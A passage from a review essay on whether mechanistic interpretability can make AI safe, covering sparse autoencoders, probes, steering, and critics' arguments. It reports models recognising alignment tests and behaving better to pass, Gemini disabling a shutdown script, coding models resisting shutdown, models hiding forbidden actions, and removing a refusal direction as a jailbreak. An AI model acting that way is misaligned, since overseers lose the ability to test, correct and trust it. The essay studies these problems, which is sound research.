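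Researchers have made some progress on weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model predicts that a sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the circuit left out the model's other main type of component. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not direct, because they trained new models with very few connections. Gao guesses that they could extend the method to existing models, and he hopes it might lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

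One reader of Gao's essay doubted that anyone could reach the final goal of complete understanding, because a person cannot hold all the detail that an AI system has absorbed from the world. Even to answer a single question with certainty, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough. But when researchers disable some parts of a network, others can take over, and some components work against the answer the model eventually gives. The reader added that anyone who accepts approximations has more or less given up the ambitious programme for the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted the work to continue, because it might produce new tools that would carry over to very different future systems.

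Nanda's objection is stronger than this one because it does not depend on full understanding being impossible. Researchers might understand most of a model and still be unable to show that the rest is safe. Nanda was unsure about predicting decades of research, and he thought interpretability was worth funding as one of several imperfect defences. But a defence that catches most problems does not show that a model has none.

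### Arguments that it can never work

Some critics go further than Nanda and argue that interpretability could never deal with deception. Dmitry Vaintrob responded to them in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. Because they claim that the approach fails in nearly every possible future, he only needed to describe plausible futures in which it works.

One general argument that complete understanding is impossible comes from cryptography. A large network has enough capacity to scramble its reasoning so thoroughly that no inspector could decode it. Vaintrob agreed, but distinguished what a network could contain from what training is likely to produce. No method can verify every possible computer program either, yet engineers have formally verified versions of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Training finds learnable algorithms, which he expected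 to be much less cryptic than the worst case. This answers the claim of impossibility well, but a model with information about the inspectors could, unlike the Linux kernel, have an incentive to hide its reasoning.

Another general argument against complete understanding is that enumerating everything in a model would take too much work. Vaintrob accepted this as well, and thought that understanding a model down to every neuron was neither likely nor desirable. He hoped instead that networks resemble physical systems in which large-scale behaviour does not depend on small details. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking vibrations in the crystals of its steel. If deception is a large-scale behaviour of this kind, an inspector might only have to check the few such behaviours that are active as the model produces each word, which could take very little work. Because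 this relies on an unproven assumption that large-scale behaviour can be separated from small details, it would provide a useful monitor but not the guarantee that Olah wanted.

Vaintrob was most sympathetic to the argument that interpretability will come too late. He thought it very likely that some strange form of advanced AI would arrive before researchers had even messy tools for tracking deception. But he believed the field was less far behind than many people assumed. He compared it to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers kept finding new regularities in atoms but did not yet know which were fundamental. He considered none of his hopeful stories more than 50% likely.

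### Whether the tools can arrive in time

Amodei called the situation a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would come three to nine years after such systems. Anthropic's goal was more ambitious than his bet, aiming for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

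Amodei wanted to narrow the gap by getting more people to work on interpretability and by restricting exports of AI chips to China. He thought the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even two full years would not close the smallest gap his dates allow. He added that partial progress still helps, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. But partial progress does much less to show that a model has no problems.

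Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay account from 2026, describes excitement in the field after early success with features in 2023, then confusion by 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. These are failures in the first two steps of a plan that depends on listing every feature and labelling each one correctly.

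In 2026 Anthropic's team, which had been the main group pursuing ambitious reverse engineering, moved away from it, as Google DeepMind had already done. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused primarily on understanding networks fully. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

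Anthropic moved away from complete understanding just as it saw a more urgent need to look inside its models. One reason for the urgency was that models had begun to misbehave in ways that needed immediate investigation. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another reason was that overseers may soon learn less from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

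Researchers did get better at detecting particular thoughts. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows which concepts a model is using before it writes anything. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box*, describes a test in which Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The concept "spider" appeared inside the model before it answered "eight". When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to six, which is good evidence that the model was using the concept. In another test, Claude worked out 3² − 2 internally while it appeared to be only copying a sentence. These results are impressive examples of best-case transparency, but they don't show how many other thoughts the lens missed.

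DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, reported that Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had found that large networks may be far easier to understand than people thought. The headline put the share of neurons with explainable functions at 90%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

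If the 90% figure holds up, it would contradict Amodei's claim that the vast majority of neurons in language models were an incoherent mixture of concepts, which was his company's reason for turning to sparse autoencoders. But in a model with a million neurons, 90% would still leave 100,000 unexplained, and Nanda's question about how much is enough would remain open. Knowing what makes a neuron respond also doesn't show what the network does with the response.

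Goodfire has no doubt that researchers can build the tools, and it says in *on optimism for interpretability* that they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. The company has a commercial interest in that view. Nobody has yet shown that a complete check works on a capable model, and the two largest teams that might have developed one have turned to more immediate problems. It would therefore be unwise to plan on having one by the end of the decade unless research speeds up a great deal.

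### AI systems as interpretability researchers

AI systems could speed up this work. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 working years to get through 30 million features and more than 8,000 to get through a billion. Anthropic therefore already uses AI systems to label the features that its sparse autoencoders find. Work on circuits is less advanced. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search.

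In 2023, Olah saw the attraction of automating interpretability, because AI seemed to be improving exponentially and interpretability might keep up best by using the same systems. He nevertheless hoped that humans could do the analysis themselves. He compared automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way no human can follow. His more serious concern was that if one AI system audits another, people need some reason to trust the auditor. Many ways around this problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods, so it would add less protection. He suggested a compromise in which AI speeds up the research while humans verify the important parts.

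Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes his concern less hypothetical. A model that tries to cover up forbidden actions might also cover up something it finds in another model. This would be harder to notice as models get better at reasoning without writing anything down.

Gao's tests could help, because researchers can check an explanation by its effect on the model without trusting whoever wrote it. But Gao expects people to discover flaws in the tests as they get better at passing them. Fast AI agents would probably find these flaws sooner, and might produce many wrong explanations that pass the tests. Humans would then have to keep improving the tests, which might become the slowest part of the work.

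Some supporters of the ambitious programme count on automation. One reader of Gao's essay judged research directions by whether they could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, possibly with a lot of AI labour added, and thought that work done now could prepare for this. Nanda admitted that he could not predict what huge numbers of AI researchers would achieve, and that they might examine every feature in detail or find an unexpected breakthrough. He thought this could well happen before superintelligence, and gave it as one of his main reasons for doubting his own pessimism. Still, he would rather use such systems first to supervise other AI directly.

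Automation may also speed up capability research. Suppose that, at today's pace, a complete check is eight years away and dangerous systems are four years away. If AI agents double the speed of both kinds of research, the check arrives in four years and the dangerous systems in two. The delay shrinks from four years to two, but the check still arrives after the dangerous systems. To arrive first, it would need more than twice the speed-up that capability research gets. Developers could arrange this by giving interpretability a larger share of their AI labour or by holding back the most powerful systems, but either would weaken their position against other companies.

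Segerie objected that an AI system able to interpret other advanced systems would already be dangerous. The objection may be too strong for an agent that does only narrow tasks such as labelling features, but it is more convincing for one that could design and carry out the whole check. Developers would have to use other methods to decide whether to trust that agent, because the check would not exist yet.

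## The case that usefulness must be shown on measurable tasks

Some researchers think an interpretability method should have to outperform the alternatives on a task that people outside the field want done. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for this in two posts and a talk at the start of December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it changed direction partly because SAEs performed worse than one of the simplest tools in the field.

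### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

During 2024 the team judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. It found designs that scored better, but researchers could not tell how a given amount of error affected what the tool could do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

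Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to the team, therefore chose to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that anyone running a chatbot would care about. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B, a chat model that anyone can download. They trained on 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) to harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that ask only how many words a dangerous request contains.

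They then tested the probes on 1,014 more prompts of the same kinds, and on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. One new disguise was an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the network. The SAE probes could use only 1 to 50 SAE features. The researchers did not expect the SAE probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompts, but thought they might on new ones. A probe that uses thousands of activations can pick up accidental cues in its training data, and limiting it to a few clean concepts should force it to rely on the right ones.

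The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
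| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | 0.0018 lower than on the raw activations | 0.048 lower |

The researchers had predicted the opposite. The last row suggests that the result is partly due to the SAE discarding information. This loss was negligible on familiar prompts but about 27 times as large on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between their features and the linear probe.

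The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. The linear probe also scored so high that an SAE could have matched it but could hardly have beaten it by a visible margin.

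The researchers could not say why the SAEs had performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have missed some of the concepts that make it up. The researchers were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should perform better.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely had an advantage. The exceptions were mainly cases where many of the training labels were wrong. They also found misleading cues like the question marks without an SAE, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Nanda and Rajamanoharan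 were co-authors of that study, so it is not fully independent, but the AxBench researchers found similar weaknesses in steering. Anthropic did report a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They accepted that one failure proves little, since the task may not suit the tool, but argued that if SAEs were as big an advance as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. In his talk, Nanda said that SAEs are good for generating explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

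### From a safety goal to a test

The team turned this experience into a general method. Researchers first name a goal that would make advanced AI safer, which the team calls a North Star. For each goal, they choose a proxy task on a current model. Success on a good proxy would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail.

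Google DeepMind's main example is a problem that Anthropic ran into before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

The ultimate aim here is to find out how well aligned a future model is, and the North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests. The proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently during tests and suppress its awareness of being tested.

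More realistic tests may work for a while, but the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them. Developers therefore had a reason to try intervening on the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers used one of the simplest methods for this. They recorded the model's activations for a prompt like "you are in a test" and for one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the second from the first to get a vector *v*. Steering replaces the model's activations *h* during a test with *h − αv*, where *α* sets the strength. With the idea of being tested partly removed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

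More complicated methods, including SAEs, did not beat a direction obtained from a single pair of prompts. Interpretability researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

The researchers then had to check that steering had made the model less aware of the test. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour the test was meant to measure. Google DeepMind doubted that this had happened, but called it an important possibility to rule out. Doing so is hard because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail. If researchers chose a direction because it produced more blackmail, their reasoning would be circular, so they need separate evidence of what the model believes about its situation.

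Anthropic's researchers began the project without a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help while exploring. The example is therefore good evidence for testing a finding on a practical problem, but weak evidence for choosing the problem first.

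The method allows projects driven by curiosity, provided that researchers set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers should find a task that confirms what they have learned or try something different. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already correct itself but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

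Sometimes the cheap methods are enough. In another of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. A model that protects itself from being switched off would be alarming, but the researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down had absolute priority, it always complied. They never had to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted after the same change.)

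Reading the chain of thought was a good first step here because it led to a prediction the researchers could test. This method will be less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to report.

### Where the method helps and where it doesn't

The method makes it much easier to say who will use a piece of research and what for. The people testing Sonnet needed a number they could trust, and steering gave them a better one. It is less clear that this changed a decision. Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers fixed broken alignment tests, but it does not describe any choice about the model's release that depended on the 8%. In terms of the causal chain, the example shows better evidence but not the next link, lower risk.

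The method's greatest strength is that every project includes a comparison with alternatives that take fewer resources. Researchers who follow it can also recognize failure, as when the SAE experiments led the team to change what it worked on. The method also helps with timing. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, arrives within two to five.

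The method includes no check for harm. Nanda said that his team looks for projects that are essential to AGI going well, that suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and that they can test on current models. A project could meet all of these conditions and still speed up AI or help an attacker. In one of the team's examples of a good test, researchers claimed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, which means that a successful test also produces a working jailbreak.

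The method also cannot guarantee that today's tasks resemble the later danger. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who work too hard on a proxy will exploit its quirks. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now" could score very well but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team sensibly recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy might differ from the goal, but researchers can find only the differences they can imagine.

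One reader of the post thought artificial examples would often be better proxies than natural ones. Some current models reveal secrets when their answers are forced to begin with words like "My secret plan is". The reader expected this trick to stop working once models are clever enough to watch for it, and suggested training a model to know about the trick and then testing it. One of the post's writers replied that this could work for a narrow question, but preferred problems that arise naturally in real models, because an artificial model may have quirks of its own. Natural problems may be too easy and artificial ones hard in the wrong way, and nobody can tell which are the better guide until the dangerous systems exist.

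Some dangers have no good proxy yet. The Google DeepMind team thinks it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors rather than words, but it does not know what such models will look like, so it would usually wait. Its companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, concentrates on an easier problem than proving that a model is safe. If a model does something bad, such as adding a security hole to code that monitors other AI systems, investigators try to establish whether it was scheming or confused. They need evidence about only one event and do not have to show that something is absent from the whole model. The team admits that this leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving everyone, which is the case many people wanted interpretability for.

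### Whether measurable tasks starve deeper work

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* directly criticizes the new approach. Looking inside a model takes extra resources, and the essay objects to judging such work against methods that don't need them. It argues that the work that survives will then be "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". In theory a researcher could pursue both understanding and better scores, but the essay predicts that scores will take priority. It argues that tools that put a model's activations into words already fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation, and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had.

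A project to stop models from acting differently when tested could help developers correct them, but Ngo worried that it might in practice become a way to collect evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. He did not count collecting such evidence as trying to solve the problem.

The team expected the complaint that it was choosing quick wins over breakthroughs, and conceded that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much research should be driven by curiosity, but agree that some of it should be. Their defence is that basic science attracts more people than its value justifies because it is enjoyable, so the next researcher to join would probably do more good on a practical problem. Researchers who are still making progress after two weeks can decide to carry on. If an ambitious method works on an important task, as Gao hopes, the team will welcome it however complicated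 it is.

This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, and the advice would stop being right if everyone followed it. Google DeepMind admits that it finds these numbers hard to judge. It believes that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but is less sure that ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded. The argument has probably weakened since December 2025, because Anthropic's team has made a similar move.

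The history of SAEs also weakens the essay's objection. Before the team adopted practical tasks, it was already trying to improve a score, the accuracy with which SAEs rebuild activations, and it learned little from that score about either understanding or usefulness. Measurable tasks also don't have to be narrow. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it, which tests understanding quite directly. But it is hard to design a task that people can pass only by understanding the model. Even in this exercise, the investigators had access to training documents that revealed the goal, and some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

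### Explanations that users can act on and auditors can check

In 2026 Orgad and colleagues asked for similar standards across the whole field. In their view, researchers who name an action that their findings support should carry it out where possible and measure the result. The group also wants researchers to compare their methods with standard alternatives, and to check that the model still does everything else as well as before and that the finding holds for other models.

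If a person will act on an explanation, the test has to involve people, because a correct explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. Orgad and colleagues want studies of whether doctors, for example, make better decisions when they see an explanation, because earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably help.

They want to judge tools for regulators by whether the tools make oversight less burdensome than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. They concede that the most important task here, supporting credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, remains largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

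Their standard is broader than Google DeepMind's in that it counts better performance as a success alongside better safety. A finding that made AI systems more capable would score well by this standard, but Leventov and Segerie would want to count it against the research.

Barez, also one of Orgad's co-authors, proposed a system for experts who know nothing about neural networks. In his example, a doctor asks why an AI system has suggested a diagnosis. The system replies that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this assumption is wrong for this patient and tells the system. An AI agent then finds the part of the model responsible, chooses a way to change it, checks for side effects and makes the correction permanent. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes, and would count an explanation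 as a failure if it made people trust a wrong answer. This is a good test, but he has so far published a research agenda rather than a working system.

Another of Barez's examples shows a risk in his plan. A model suggests a lung infection for a patient who has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight. Barez considers jet lag more probable, and would have the system steer the model towards better answers in similar cases. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. If a doctor made this correction permanent, the model would become more dangerous for the next patient with these symptoms. The system would need some way to check the experts as well as the model.

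Auditors also need to know whether the interpretability research itself is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare the results. To deal with such cases, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add criticisms, failed experiments and replications to a paper at any time after publication. Experts would turn the best practices into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which arguments each claim depends on.

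Barez is also an author of this paper, so the three proposals are less independent than they look. But Lan and colleagues address a problem that a proxy task can miss, which is that a steering method may work well even though the researchers' explanation of why it works is wrong. A hospital or regulator relying on that explanation would discover the error only when the method failed in a new setting.

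## The case that other safety work achieves more

An interpretability method can pass a practical test and still be a poor use of its developers' time if they could have made AI safer by doing something else. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie listed this first among his three main disagreements with Nanda's list. He wrote that whenever somebody wants to achieve something with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

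Under the strictest version of this argument, interpretability gets credit for a benefit only if no other method could achieve it with less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behavioural test takes one year of a researcher's time and has a 60% chance of solving some safety problem, while an interpretability project takes two years and has a 50% chance. The project would then get no credit. This rule is too harsh, because the test has a 40% chance of failing. If the two outcomes are independent, trying both raises the chance of success to 80%, so interpretability adds 20 percentage points. A fair critic would then ask whether two more years of behavioural testing would add more than that.

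The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a similar case in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which is about machine learning in general rather than catastrophic risk. She argued that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and can often reach those ends without it. For example, a bank that suspects its lending model of treating women unfairly can compare the decisions for men and women with similar finances, then correct the training data and retrain the model without learning how it works. This argument is convincing when people can observe the outcome they care about, as the bank can, but developers cannot observe harm that a deceptive model has not yet caused.

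### Regulation, deception and prediction

Segerie went through Nanda's list entry by entry and often named a more direct route to the same benefit. For instance, Nanda thought regulators could write better rules if they had tools for looking inside models. Segerie would rather have researchers work on regulation itself, by building benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, writing definitions that policymakers can use, and setting up organisations for auditing and licensing. He cited Ngo's career advice that someone with no background could advance knowledge on such a topic within six months, though Ngo otherwise defends interpretability. He also thought a public statement on AI risk had already produced more coordination than interpretability probably ever would.

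Segerie's best comparison is probably with behavioural tests, which regulators can require without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a regulator who relies only on its behaviour will approve it for the wrong reason.

Nanda also hoped that researchers would find deception inside a real model and use it to convince sceptics. Segerie thought that if DeepMind ever announced such a discovery, it would most likely have come from ordinary prompts. He suggested training small models to deceive, and watching larger ones for what deception requires, such as long-term goals and awareness of their own situation.

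So far he has been largely right about how the evidence would arrive. In a guide for researchers seeking grants, Open Philanthropy (2025) cites several studies in which researchers put models in carefully chosen situations and observed them. The models appeared to deceive their supervisors without being told to. Open Philanthropy also asks for work on whether these models were only playing a role, which is harder to tell from behaviour, and suggests changing parts of the situation to see what triggers the deception. Nanda's colleagues used the same approach to show that Gemini's resistance to being shut down was due to confusion.

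Segerie wanted to go further and prevent hidden plans by keeping models' reasoning in plain English. This approach relies on a set of hypotheses to which Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had given a 20% chance and Segerie gave about 60%. Reading a model's reasoning takes less work than reverse engineering the model, but the reasoning can mislead. Nanda told Wiblin about models that would agree that magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, and also that aluminium has a higher one than magnesium. They wrote out plausible arguments each time and never mentioned that the order of the question had affected the answer. Nanda thought it mattered more whether a model could carry out a complicated plan without writing any of it down.

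Segerie recommended reading new conference papers and following experiments with AI agents as ways to predict future systems. He pointed out that DALL·E 2 could not spell words in its pictures, and that two months later Google's Imagen could. Nobody had needed to interpret either model to find this out. Researchers also discovered that a network can suddenly start to solve unfamiliar problems long after it has memorised its training examples. They found this effect, called grokking, before anyone looked inside a network to explain it.

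These examples are persuasive about abilities, which anyone can measure, but much less so about motives. We cannot tell from past test scores whether the next model will behave well because it has good aims or because it expects someone to be watching. Interpretability research has not yet predicted this either.

In all three comparisons, Segerie did not estimate how much his alternatives would lower risk, and he said that he would not argue much for them. He showed that they are more direct, but direct work can still fail, for example when a government ignores good advice on regulation. Shah's complaint that the objections to interpretability apply to most alignment research is relevant here too.

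### The same standard as other engineering

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, thought people were too easily impressed by interpretability results. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts begun in February 2023, he tells a story about two researchers trying to fix an image classifier with racial biases. Its moral is that a difficult or interesting method deserves no more credit than an easy one that fixes the same fault.

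Casper also listed useful things that researchers had done without analysing circuits, and asked readers how excited they would have been if a team studying circuits had done them. Segerie's example was from 2023, when researchers found text that made state-of-the-art chatbots ignore their safeguards. They did this without explaining anything inside the models. He thought safety researchers would have been wildly excited about the same result if it had come from mechanistic interpretability.

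Casper wanted researchers to show that they could do at least one of three things with an explanation:

- predict how a model will handle new and interesting inputs
- change what the model does by making targeted edits
- replace a model that does a non-trivial task with a simpler program that does the same.

Casper accused much of the field of choosing easy examples, working on toy problems and depending on huge amounts of expert labour. He and his colleagues built a benchmark to compare interpretability tools more fairly, which he discussed in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). They hid Trojans in neural networks and tested whether the tools could help find them. A Trojan is a planted rule, such as "call any picture with this sticker a dog". Because the researchers had planted the rules, they knew the right answers, which they never do with a naturally trained model. Casper thought that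 finding Trojans was technically very similar to finding deception, since both involve bad behaviour with a trigger that developers are unlikely to come across in testing.

Casper considered the study of models' internals the key to dealing with deception, but he denied that mechanistic interpretability was the only way to do it. He was keen on latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations to find internal states that lead to bad behaviour, and then train the model to behave well in those states. They can do this without explaining what the states mean. Segerie was also cautiously excited about it, though he warned that a model could still become deceptive in states that developers had not tried.

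Judging a tool by whether it beats established methods is reasonable when somebody proposes to use it now. This test is less informative about research that may take ten years, because a promising new method can lose to an established one at first. Casper himself called the automatic translation of networks into programs possibly the biggest challenge for the field, and nobody could expect it to beat fine-tuning straight away.

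### The field's record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) reviewed about a decade of mechanistic interpretability research and concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. They describe a series of methods that excited people and then disappointed them.

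| Method | What researchers hoped to learn | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (from 2015) | What each neuron in an image classifier responds to | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to make sense of |
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an image decided the answer | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
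| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT, an early language model | What the neuron does | The pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset (2021) |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights (2023) | Which components carry out a task | It took months, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts a model uses | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

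This record is a good reason to be sceptical of the next exciting result, but it is weaker evidence that all future methods will fail, especially as saliency maps have little to do with reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstated one setback in the newsletter version of their essay by writing that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. The website version correctly limits this to sparse autoencoders.

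Hendrycks and Hiscott think the failures have a common cause. AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out nearly all of that information. It will also leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, where accidents often happen.

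Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Amodei compared the tools he wanted to an MRI scan, and Hendrycks and Hiscott add that even a real MRI shows which areas of a brain are active and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

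Hendrycks has a stake in this recommendation because he helped develop representation engineering. Representation engineering is also close to probes and steering, so it counts as interpretability in the broad sense. The essay is therefore as much an argument for moving resources within interpretability as for moving them out of it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since made a similar shift away from complete reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and want safety plans to assume that the mechanistic approach will not work.

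### Building a system instead of explaining one

Another approach is to design AI systems that people can understand from the start. In *Cars and Elephants*, David Krueger (2022) imagined someone who needs safe transport choosing between a broken-down car, which stands for a system designed this way, and a healthy elephant, which stands for a trained neural network. The elephant already works but is hard to turn into a safe vehicle, whereas a mechanic can replace the car's faulty parts.

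People can fully understand a network by reverse engineering it only if it consists of parts simple enough for them to understand. In that case, engineers may be able to build a system from such parts themselves. Krueger claimed only that building such systems may be better than reverse engineering and that people should seriously consider it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that nobody has a car to repair. He compared attempts at designed AI to two toddlers in a car costume making "vroom" noises. He argued that nobody yet knows the principles of how an engine for thinking would work, so researchers study the elephant to learn them. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder as well, because people would have to learn those principles from its tools. He added that most researchers justified the work by the hope of catching deception, which is a different aim.

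Wentworth also argued that designers would need interpretability to know what the parts of their system mean. Suppose engineers build a planning system with a separate part that scores each plan for harm. They can train it to give the right scores on thousands of examples, but it may have learned to detect violent words instead of harm. The score would then not measure harm, even though the design is easy to understand on paper. Krueger thought that experiments or a better theory of training might also give engineers confidence in such a part, without their necessarily having to reverse engineer it.

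Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked on models' internals at Redwood Research, thought Krueger's standard was too high. He argued that researchers could get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that people would need to understand such details to tell whether a model was lying. Greenblatt's argument is also a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because an explanation of one behaviour can be short even if the whole model is too complicated to explain.

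Nanda replied that people might recognise the parts of a network and still be unable to put them together, because the parts connect in such subtle ways. Krueger accepted that recognising a circuit might be easier than designing one. But training does not produce a labelled circuit, and researchers still have to find it. He concluded that it was probably best to do some of both.

Large neural networks still do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand, which supports Wentworth and Nanda. Even Segerie doubted that his own example of a more understandable design, cognitive emulation, was practical. In this design, several weaker models do the work of a stronger one by sending each other messages in plain English. Segerie thought this would make a system much easier to understand than interpretability ever could, but he expected it to be "an engineering nightmare" that developers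 would probably never use. Gao's work on networks with very few connections is a compromise between the two approaches, since training still finds the solution but the researchers make it easier to explain.

### How researchers and money are divided

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose a researcher would lower risk by two units a year in interpretability and by three in evaluations. Choosing interpretability would still be useful, but it would lower risk by one unit a year less than choosing evaluations.

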